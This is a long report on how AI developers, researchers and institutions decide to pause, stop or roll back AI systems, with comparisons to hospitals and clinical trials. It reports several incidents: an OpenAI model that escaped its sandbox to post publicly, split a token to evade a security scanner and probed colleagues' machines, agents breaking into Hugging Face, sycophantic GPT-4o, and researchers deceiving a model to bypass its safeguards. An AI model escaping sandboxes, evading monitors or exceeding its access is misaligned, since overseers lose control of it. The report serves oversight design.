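Hospitals have tested whether giving staff the right to call for urgent help is enough. Patients often show warning signs for hours before their hearts stop. Any ward nurse or doctor who sees these signs can call a medical emergency team, which is a group of specialists. The written criteria for calling include very fast or slow breathing, low blood pressure and a sudden loss of alertness, but staff can also call because they are seriously worried.

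In the MERIT trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005), researchers randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce medical emergency teams, while the other 11 continued as before. Over six months, staff made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions at the hospitals with the teams and 3.1 at the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

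One likely reason is that staff often didn't call. They had explicit criteria, training and permission to do so, but only 30% of patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care had received a visit from the team. The trial doesn't establish whether more calls would have saved lives. Serious events were rare, and both groups of hospitals improved during the study, which made any effect of the teams harder to detect.

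AI developers have an advantage over those hospitals because software can call for help. A ward nurse had to measure the patient's breathing, compare it with the criteria and decide to call. OpenAI's monitors do the equivalent automatically for the most severe alerts. But the responder still has to decide whether to pause, and could hesitate for the same reasons as the nurse.

Stop-work authority in industry has a similar weakness. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) investigated what helps and hinders workers in using it. Their title quotes a remark: *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."* An employee who stops a job has to face waiting colleagues and a supervisor with a schedule. If the danger was real, she may get little credit because nobody sees the accident she prevented.

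People sometimes carry on because they misunderstand a warning, not only because they are under pressure to continue. On April 20, 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico had the authority to stop work when a test of the well showed a pressure reading that should have alarmed them. According to the official commission's report, *Deep Water* (2011), they discussed the reading, accepted a mistaken explanation for it and went on. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died. Courage would not have helped a worker who believed the explanation, but a rule requiring them to stop until somebody had proved it might have.

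This is the best argument for OpenAI's rule, and it also applies to pressure on junior staff. An engineer six months into her job might receive a severe alert on a Sunday, and the research lead might join the call to assure her that the agents are only doing what the test asks of them. The rule lets her agree that he is probably right and still pause the run, because it requires more certainty than that. Without it, she would have to tell him that she doesn't trust his judgement.

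The pause-by-default rule protects the on-call employee only if managers enforce it when it is inconvenient. If the research lead can get her to write "false positive" after 29 minutes without giving evidence, she is again the one who has to justify a pause. A developer could require a second person from outside the research team to sign off each decision to continue. This would not delay a pause in an emergency, since the run pauses if nobody signs.

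A developer can also measure whether staff use their authority, as the MERIT study did. It would count the severe alerts that nobody cleared within 30 minutes and calculate how often responders paused the run after them. If the figure were close to the hospitals' 30%, the company would know that responders usually didn't follow its rule.

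## Stopping research that scientists are free to run

A responder who pauses a research run often interrupts a colleague who needed nobody's permission to start it. Scientists with protected research autonomy may be free to choose their questions, use computing resources, publish their results, and work without the safeguards that their employer applies to its products.

University researchers have the strongest claim to choose their questions and publish the answers. Switzerland, for example, guarantees freedom of research in its constitution. University researchers usually have little computing power of their own, but they can buy access to a commercial model, which the university cannot shut down.

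In a company laboratory, the employer owns the computers and the results and can cancel a project for almost any reason, so researchers' autonomy depends mostly on custom and on managers' wish to keep good scientists. But these researchers can run thousands of agents at once, often with some product safeguards switched off, as in ExploitGym. Outsiders can't easily tell who grants this exemption. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe sandboxes (sealed environments for running code) and lists of permitted commands, but don't identify who writes the rules these controls enforce.

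Autonomy plausibly slows a halt. An outsider who sees an odd log entry in another team's experiment can't tell whether the team expected it. She may not know whose run it is, and she will hesitate to ruin a month of someone else's work.

Researchers' freedom could plausibly make a halt faster instead. They read a model's output before anyone else, and they can end their own run without asking. They may also report more if they don't fear being overruled, as Aghion and Tirole's economic model suggests. If this effect is stronger, we should usually see researchers raise the alarm about their own work first.

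### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, on November 15, 2022, with a public demonstration that could summarise papers and write encyclopedia articles. According to AIPressRoom, the false information it produced appalled many people. On November 17, the developers said they had paused the demonstration (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022).

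It's unclear who at Meta decided to withdraw Galactica. Yann LeCun, the company's chief scientist, had defended the model, and Hasnain (2022), a blog post quoting MIT Technology Review, includes his irritated tweet about the withdrawal. He may have opposed the decision, or agreed to it and resented the critics.

The developers had not raised the alarm themselves. A year later, a team member quoted by Willison (2023) wrote that the eight people who built the model "lost situational awareness" at launch. They knew what critics might say, but with their workload they released the demonstration without checks. Autonomy let the small team launch quickly, but working closely with the model didn't help them see the problem in time.

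Meta closed the demonstration quickly, but it lost little by doing so. The demonstration had no paying customers, and one of its purposes was to learn what scientists would ask, which the team could partly do in two days. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay even faster in 2016, after 16 hours, when users had taught it to post racist messages. Public embarrassment may matter more in such cases than how a company divides authority. Meta also kept offering Galactica's models to researchers after the demonstration closed, and it couldn't recall any copies that people had already downloaded.

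### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments. Some of the programs that wrote them tailored their arguments to a user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics, which another model had guessed from the user's past posts.

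The university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called the study "exceptionally challenging", according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. But the researchers told participants nothing until the study was over and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

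The researchers later said in their defense that the committee had approved their approach. But in a statement quoted by 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said that the committee's assessments "are recommendations that are not legally binding" and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) adds that the committee has no power to reject a study.

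Several other parties could have stopped at least part of the experiment.

| Who | What they could stop | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Any comment, or the whole study | Finished collecting their data |
| Ethics committee | Nothing | Gave advice in April 2024 |
| University | Work by its own staff | Issued a formal warning after the study |
| Forum moderators | Posts and accounts on the forum | Learned of the study on March 17, 2025, after it had ended |
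| Reddit | Accounts anywhere on the site | Hid some accounts' posts early on, and banned all the accounts after the disclosure |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to the models they supplied | Probably didn't know |

Reddit came closest to stopping the experiment while it was running. Within two weeks, it had "shadow-banned" 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The other 13 stayed active for months. Reddit's lawyer said the company hadn't known about the study, so its controls had presumably caught suspicious accounts without anyone realizing they were connected. Similarly, OpenAI's responders repaired the package store in July 2026 but didn't notice that the agents were cooperating.

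A moderator who suspected a study in January would still have struggled to find the person in charge. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards, and that none of its researchers were working on it at the time. Other reports described the team as university employees. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she didn't know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

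The researchers were best placed to object, and they said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the programs claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a painful experience, in 43% of the comments. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. If the researchers did check everything, they read these claims and posted them anyway. They also falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent, and told it not to worry about ethics. They may have done this to keep the model from refusing, which would mean they had exempted themselves from a product's safeguards.

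The experiment therefore counts against the idea that researchers who are free to act as they choose will stop when they see trouble. Its researchers had all the information and the clearest authority to stop, but they wanted the result and believed that the question justified breaking the rules. Jaidka and Ahmed write in their abstract that the study was "halted following ethical backlash", but they also report that it was over before anyone objected, so the backlash stopped only its publication.

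A stricter review might have prevented the worst parts of the study. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have required the moderators' permission and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterwards. She added that she might not have foreseen a program pretending to be a trauma therapist. A committee that reviews a plan once can't react to what the AI does later, unless someone is required to report it to the committee.

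The University of Zurich promised a stricter process, but its later guidance still mostly covers what happens before a study. According to its guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the ethics committee meets about every two months and can register a group of studies for up to four years. Researchers decide whether a change of plan is big enough to need a new application. The guide describes no way to stop a running study. For studies in which a participant might collapse, as when researchers take blood, the committee usually requires a doctor who can arrive within ten minutes. An equivalent for an online experiment could be a named person who can switch off every account and whom the forum's moderators can reach.

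### OpenAI's long-running model

The same conflict can arise when a researcher is using a model to solve a problem and the model misbehaves to solve it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, 2026. The same day, it disclosed that it had earlier paused employees' use of a different kind of system, a model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, a result the company announced about two months before the disclosure.

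In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on the company's internal Slack, but the public benchmark's rules called for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then made the public submission. In another task, a scanner blocked the model for using a secret login token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them while its program ran. It openly told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

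That second case supports the argument that researchers see trouble first. Each step could have looked harmless to a program that checked actions one at a time, but the employee who set the task could read the model's explanation. OpenAI doesn't say whether that employee reported the problem or a monitor found it.

OpenAI paused internal access "due to incidents like these", but doesn't say who decided or how long the decision took. Access had been back for several weeks by July 20, so the pause probably began in June or earlier. If so, some people at OpenAI judged sandbox escapes serious enough to withdraw a model around June 27, when on-call staff advised against stopping ExploitGym. Those staff may not have heard about the pause. OpenAI was able to stop one group of researchers from using a valuable model while other teams continued using theirs.

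The pause couldn't undo the GitHub submission. OpenAI says it closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen the method. Six later records on the benchmark cite it, including one set by an Anthropic model that another company was testing. A faulty or dangerous method would have spread in the same way.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. A security team might well rate that case as more severe, and no one outside OpenAI checked the ratings.

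The new monitor can pause a session, but the user may resume it if she thinks the alarm was false. She knows the task best, so she can decide quickly and is often right. She also has the most to lose from a pause, because she wants the answer and may have waited two days for it. The August rule pages three teams for the most severe alerts, so it relies less on her judgment.

### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

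Medicine has dealt with this conflict for decades. The doctors who run a trial want to finish it, while some of their patients may be getting the worse treatment. Many large trials therefore have a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. Before the trial starts, the board and the sponsor agree on when the board will look at the data and what would justify stopping it.

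The investigators choose the question, design the trial and publish the findings. In a blinded trial, they don't know which patients are getting which treatment, but the board can compare the groups. After each review, the board recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor decides, but would need a very good reason to ignore its own board. A doctor can take a patient off the treatment immediately, without waiting for the board.

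Checking the results repeatedly makes a mistaken stop more likely. Researchers usually summarise the results as $z$, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. With a single look, a useless treatment produces a $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time. If the board looks five times and stops whenever $z$ passes 1.96 in either direction, the chance of a mistaken stop rises to about 14%.

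In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls with each look. For five equally spaced looks, the boundary at look $k$ is

$z_k = 2.04\sqrt{5/k}$

which keeps the total chance of a mistaken stop at 5%. In the invented trial below, 2,000 patients are split equally between a new drug and a standard one, and the board looks after every 400. At each look, 15% of the patients on the new drug have died and 8% of the others.

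| Look | Patients so far | Boundary ($z$) | Chance of passing it at this look if the drugs are equal | $z$ in the example | Extra deaths on the new drug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 400 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 2.19 | 14 |
| 2 | 800 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 3.10 | 28 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2.63 | 0.8% | 3.80 (stop) | 42 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2.28 | 2.3% | – | – |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.04 | 4.1% | – | – |

The board would recommend stopping at the third look. It could have been fairly confident of the harm at the first, and another 28 excess deaths occurred before the boundary allowed it to stop. For this reason, boards often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and they can recommend stopping on other grounds if something alarming happens.

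Even then, stopping takes time. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of hormone therapy, the board recommended ending one part on May 31, 2002, after breast cancers crossed the boundary set for harm. The women stopped taking the pills in early July, five weeks later. That delay may be acceptable for a risk that builds up over years, but it would be far too long for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

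AI incidents rarely produce such clean figures, because there is usually no comparison group and no outcome defined in advance. Patients in a trial can be counted separately, but the 1,200 agents on the message board copied one another's ideas, so a statistician might have to treat them as a single case. A model in training also changes between checks. One break-in can be enough to justify a stop, whereas one death in a trial of very sick patients usually isn't.

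O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is also unsuited to emergencies, because it requires the most evidence at the beginning. It does so because stopping a trial early can leave the medical question unanswered for good. Engineers can often restart a paused run with little loss, so a pause-by-default rule requires the least evidence at the beginning. A developer could still use this kind of boundary for common, minor misbehaviour, for example to decide whether a new model tries to leave its sandbox more often than the last one did on the same tasks.

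The board may be more useful to AI developers than its statistics. A developer could give an independent group regular access to a long project's logs and agree with the group on what would justify a stop. On-call staff would handle emergencies, as doctors do for individual patients, and the group would advise on whether to continue the project. If the Zurich researchers had been required to report to such a group after two weeks, the group would have learned that Reddit had already hidden 21 of their 34 accounts.

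### The question and the run

A researcher's freedom to study whether agents can break into software doesn't give her the right to keep these particular agents running. If the run is stopped, she can still study the question with a better sandbox or fewer agents. The persuasion study's question was also legitimate, and others have investigated it with people's consent. In an experiment described in The Atlantic, believers in conspiracy theories volunteered to talk to an AI, and about a quarter of them lost faith in their beliefs after three exchanges.

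The distinction is less clear when only one method can answer the question. The Zurich researchers argued that people who know they are in a study don't behave like people facing a real manipulator. If they were right, forbidding secret experiments leaves part of their question unanswered. That loss may be acceptable, but whoever stops the run should acknowledge it.

People can also abuse the power to stop research. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site. The company said it was protecting users' privacy, and the researchers accused it of silencing them. Inside an AI developer, a product manager could call a test dangerous to keep its results from embarrassing the company a week before a launch. Even a brief pause might delay the results until they no longer mattered. The Coalition for Independent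 Technology Research, a network of researchers, exists partly to defend the right to do ethical research on technology's effects on society.

A company-wide halt can do similar damage even when it is made in good faith. Research on controlling models needs the same computers as research on making them more capable, and the halt stops both. When OpenAI restricted its research systems in August 2026, it gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into secured environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

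The best protection against abuse is probably to allow stops only for what a run does, such as contacting an outside computer, and not for what it finds. The person who orders the stop should record the reason the same day, and engineers should save the model's state and all results so far. Someone outside the research and product teams should then review the decision by a fixed deadline. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the run should stay paused and a more senior person should take over the dispute.

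A developer can also publish how many runs it stopped and why. If it regularly stopped tests that made its products look bad but let equally risky work on new capabilities continue, its staff would notice first, and outsiders could ask about it.

Publication needs separate rules, because holding back a paper doesn't stop an experiment that has already ended. The forum's moderators asked the university to block publication of the Zurich study, arguing that it would encourage more experiments without consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, given the study's insights and what it considered minimal risks. The researchers later decided not to publish, so other scientists may never be able to check their claim that the programs were more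 persuasive than people.

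## Rolling back or changing a model in public use

Stopping an experiment mostly affects the people running it, but withdrawing a public model also hurts customers who had nothing to do with the fault. A developer will therefore usually look for a less drastic measure. In their 2023 framework, O'Brien and colleagues sorted the available measures into five groups.

They describe what each measure does but don't estimate how long it takes. The speeds below are rough estimates for a developer that runs the model on its own systems and has prepared the measure in advance.

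| Measure | What it needs | Likely speed | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block some users, or admit only an approved list | Knowledge of who the users are, including people who reach the model through another company's app | Minutes for a known account, days or more to identify a group | People blocked by mistake; with an approved list, everyone who isn't on it |
| Limit how often people use the model | Counters on prompts, users or applications | Minutes to hours | Heavy users and companies with automated work |
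| Restrict a capability or feature | A filter or switch; otherwise retraining | Minutes to hours with a switch, weeks with retraining | People who use the feature harmlessly |
| Forbid a use or remove a tool | Checks on what customers do with the model | Minutes to remove a tool, days or more to enforce a ban | Customers in that line of work |
| Shut the model down | Control of every copy | Minutes to hours | Everyone who depends on it |

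The measures suit different harms. A limit on use only slows the model's output, which helps against mass-produced disinformation but hardly at all if a single answer explains how to make a weapon. A filter can block that answer but leaves the capability in the model. Training the model to refuse also leaves the capability there, and O'Brien and colleagues note that it only steers the model away from dangerous outputs.

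A restriction that takes minutes to impose can stay in place for months. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. This lets people run agents without interruption for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It needs several months to identify the attackers and tighten its controls before it can raise the limit again.

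Developers were using some of these measures before the framework existed. By September 2023, OpenAI had blocked users in Italy and withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. Since then, Google has switched off a single feature, OpenAI has restored an earlier version of a model, and xAI has tried limits based on subscription, type of image and country. OpenAI also has automatic triggers for some of its research. These public incidents don't show that the companies were following the framework, since most of the measures are obvious responses to a problem. They also don't show whether developers have adopted the parts that involve outsiders, such as fallbacks written into customers' contracts or an independent review before a model returns.

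### Preparing to act quickly

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, watches what happens and then extends it to more users. Suppose a fault takes two days to notice. If everyone gets the new version at once, every user is exposed to the fault for two days. If 1% of users have the new version on the first day and 10% on the second, the total exposure is about 18 times smaller.

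That calculation assumes a fault is as easy to notice with fewer users, which often isn't true. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A trial of 500,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Staged release therefore works best for common faults, and it works only if someone is measuring something that would reveal them.

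A feature switch is a setting that turns off one function, such as drawing people, while the rest of the product keeps working. Engineers have to build it before launch, and it has to cover every way users can reach the function.

A developer can restore an earlier version only if it has the old weights, the old instructions and surrounding software that still works with both. It can also keep a weaker model running as a reserve. This model needs fewer machines and may lack the dangerous ability, but it does customers' work less well.

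These preparations also affect who can make the decision. A company might let an on-call responder turn off one feature or return a tenth of users to last week's version, even if it would never let them withdraw the whole product. Preparation can also remove the need for some approvals. O'Brien and colleagues cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that preparation had helped minimise red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot after complaints in 2023.

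### Hours, a day or weeks

A chatbot's developer puts written instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Someone can change them by editing the text, and the new version takes effect at the next request. Most of the time goes into finding wording that works and checking that it doesn't cause a different problem.

Restoring an earlier version takes longer because a large service runs on many machines, and each has to load the old weights. If engineers switched all of them at once, the service would be down while they loaded. If they switch 5% at a time and spend an hour loading and checking each batch, they need 20 hours. A company could switch faster by keeping the old version running on spare machines, but it would be paying for machines that mostly sit idle.

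Retraining takes weeks because engineers have to find out what went wrong in training, train a corrected model and evaluate it again. Finding the fault can take many tests because OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one update. Testing ten adjustments one at a time takes ten tests, but testing every combination takes 1,023. As a rough guide to the normal pace, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks.

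Even the quickest of these may be too slow for an automated system. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. For failures like that, O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic cut-offs like those at stock exchanges and nuclear plants.

### OpenAI's flattering update

When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI first changed the model's instructions and then restored an earlier version. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

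Most of what is known about the launch decision comes from OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy either, although some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

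OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impression and the figures. It wrote that "we decided to launch the model" because the users in the trial had liked it. Neither account says who "we" were or how senior the people were who heard the testers' doubts. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so the testers could apparently advise against the update but not stop it.

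The trial was weaker evidence than it looked. One change in the update had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it too would have favoured agreeable answers. A larger trial would not have helped, because it would have had the same bias.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched the results over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

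OpenAI finished the rollback about five days after the first users received the update. It took roughly three of those days to notice and understand the problem, less than one to decide on a rollback, and one to carry it out. An instant rollback would have saved one day. Acting on the testers' doubts would have saved all five, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If this happens often, always acting on their doubts would block many good updates.

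The company's two accounts differ in what they admit. The first, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to the night of April 29, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and doesn't mention the testers. The second, published three days later, describes the testers' doubts, calls the launch "the wrong call" and says that several changes that had each looked good may together have caused the problem. Neither account mentions an outside review.

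OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It did not say whether a tester could block a launch alone or would still have to persuade someone else.

### Gemini's images of people

Google was able to respond more narrowly in February 2024 because the fault was in one feature, the image generation it had added to its Gemini chatbot about three weeks earlier. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) describes critics' anger at pictures that showed historical figures with the wrong race. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on February 22, the same week the images went viral.

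The next day, Google published Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, which explained the fault. Engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless prompts.

Google could act before repairing either fault. It stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, including harmless ones, and left the rest of Gemini running. Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised extensive testing before the feature returned but gave no date. He wrote that "we" had made the decision, without saying who took part.

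### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on his social network, X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. California time the night before had accidentally restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies, so this must have happened at about 3 p.m. on July 8.

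xAI says that it noticed the posts that morning and "immediately began investigating". If its staff noticed at 8 a.m., Grok went on posting for about seven hours while they looked into it. They later ran experiments to find the lines responsible, which they could have done just as well with Grok switched off. A pause-by-default rule would have had them stop it first.

The 16-hour figure also depends on when xAI chose to start counting. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had told Grok over the July 4 weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that the antisemitic posts came afterwards. Musk gave a different explanation in a July 12 post quoted by Maginative (2025), saying that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, changing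 the instructions could reduce the problem, but solving it would require a newly trained model.

Switching Grok off did not remove the copies people had already made of its posts. When users asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme (Willison, 2025), so xAI had to change the prompts again.

### Grok's sexualised images

xAI was much slower the following winter. In late December 2025, people discovered that they could tag Grok under a photograph on X and have it undress the person in the picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. That is about 2,100 such images of children for every day that the feature stayed on.

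X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based partly on interviews with former employees. The safety teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Gold reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that X's safety teams had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, and that three senior members of xAI's small safety team had announced their departures a few weeks earlier.

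On January 1, an xAI employee replied to a complaint on X that the team was "looking into" tighter guardrails. The next day, Grok posted that "we" were urgently fixing the problem, but a chatbot's reply is not evidence that anyone at xAI had decided anything. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that Grok had also written a widely quoted "apology" because a user asked for one. On January 3, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. By then, X was suspending some accounts and removing images, but the feature remained available.

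On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). TechSpot (2026) found that the restriction applied only when free users asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or in its app by pressing and holding the picture.

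X extended the restriction to paying users on January 14. It said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that X would block users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. The flood of sexualised images on Grok's public account subsided, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. But when nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on February 3, it still sometimes made sexualised pictures of people even when the reporters told it that those people had not consented. X was still adding restrictions for British users in October, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

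Google had started with a broad restriction that it could narrow once it understood the fault. xAI instead widened a narrow restriction as people found gaps in it, so the public continued to be harmed in the meantime.

### Is concentrated authority faster?

The table leaves out X's action against individual accounts and counts only changes to what the model could do.

| Case | First public sign | First action | Full correction | Known decision-maker |
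|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | Week of February 19, 2024 | February 22: feature switched off | No date given at the time | Nobody named |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | By April 27, 2025 | April 27: new instructions | About April 29: previous version restored | Nobody named |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 8, 2025 | July 8: replies paused | By July 11 according to xAI, though Musk still saw a deeper fault on July 12 | Nobody named |
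| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | January 9, 2026: limited to subscribers on X | Not by February 3 | Nobody named; Musk reportedly disliked restrictions |

xAI was the quickest of the three companies in one case and the slowest in the other. It paused Grok's replies on the day of the antisemitic posts. In January, it took eight days after its employee's reply to impose a partial restriction, and 13 days to extend it to paying users. If concentrated authority is faster, xAI should have been the quickest in both cases, because Musk controls both xAI and X and takes a close interest in Grok. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom Grok had depicted in sexualised images and who was in a custody dispute with Musk, told the Washington Post that he could stop the abuse single-handedly.

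The most likely reason is that Musk wanted different things in the two cases. One of Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about limits on the image generator at a recent meeting. The feature may also have been good for business. Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. In contrast, xAI had little to gain from a chatbot that praised Hitler. xAI and Musk did not answer the Washington Post's questions, so this account rests largely on unnamed sources.

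The confusion between X and xAI might also explain why warnings in 2025 led to no action, since safety staff can't escalate a problem if they don't know whom to call. It doesn't explain the delay after January 3, because by then Musk was posting about the problem himself. When one person holds all the authority and doesn't want to stop, staff who disagree have no one else to ask.

Outside pressure may have mattered more than either. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, two days before X extended its restriction (Ofcom, 2026).

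Four publicised cases involving different faults can't show what effect the structure of authority has. OpenAI could return to a good earlier version, and Google could do without the affected feature for a while. Nobody outside these companies knows how they made the decisions, so a single executive at Google or OpenAI may have acted as freely as Musk could. The cases are known because they embarrassed the companies in public, so faults that staff quietly fixed in an hour are missing. A fair test would need to compare many similar faults at companies known to divide authority differently.

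### When customers depend on the model

The quick responses caused customers little disruption. ChatGPT's users got back the version they had used the week before, and Gemini's image feature was only three weeks old. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once many other products depend on a model, because a shutdown could break those products and send customers to a competitor. In some industries, a shutdown could also lead to deaths.

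A fallback reduces that cost and so lowers the level of suspicion at which stopping makes sense. The earlier formula for a pause needs one addition, the probability $r$ that the fallback has the same fault:

$q > \dfrac{cD + R}{(1-r)\,hD}$

Suppose a model may have a fault that does $5 million of harm an hour. Shutting it down for two hours would cost customers $1 million an hour, and restarting it would cost $100,000. Without a fallback, the developer should stop the model only if the chance of preventable harm is above 21%. If an older model can handle most of the tasks, customers lose only $200,000 an hour and the threshold falls to 5%. A 30% chance that the older model has the same fault raises the threshold to about 7%. A manager who thinks there is a 10% chance of real harm should therefore leave the model running if there is no fallback, but switch to the older model if there is one,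 even with a 30% chance that it shares the fault.

The developer and its customers have to agree on a fallback before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that allow the developer to restrict a model and that require customers in safety-critical work to keep a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts that promise a minimum amount of service should make an exception for such emergencies, or the developer will be under pressure to bring back a dangerous model. The two sides should also settle refunds in advance, and the developer should know which customers to call first.

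A contract can't guarantee that the substitute works. O'Brien and colleagues concede that some customers will prepare badly whatever they have signed. Some substitutes also fail for technical reasons. A product that sends very long documents to a model, for example, will break if the older model can't process that much text at once.

Attackers can still reach a model that is available only to essential customers if they break into those customers' accounts. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, outsiders have learned to get around a model's filters, and the company decides against keeping the model available to approved customers because of this risk.

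In another hypothetical case, a list of essential customers makes an automatic shutdown easier to accept. Starting at 1 a.m., a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. When users mark 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory, the system cuts off everyone except the essential customers. By 5 a.m., the security team works out that someone or something has broken into the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down completely, as the company's written plan allows.

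The example also shows that a trigger can come late. Only about a tenth of the bad answers go to people who can mark them, and the rest go to automated systems. By the time complaints reach 3%, about 30% of all the model's answers are wrong. A developer that sets such a limit needs to know what share of failures its users would report.

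## When other companies or governments share the decision

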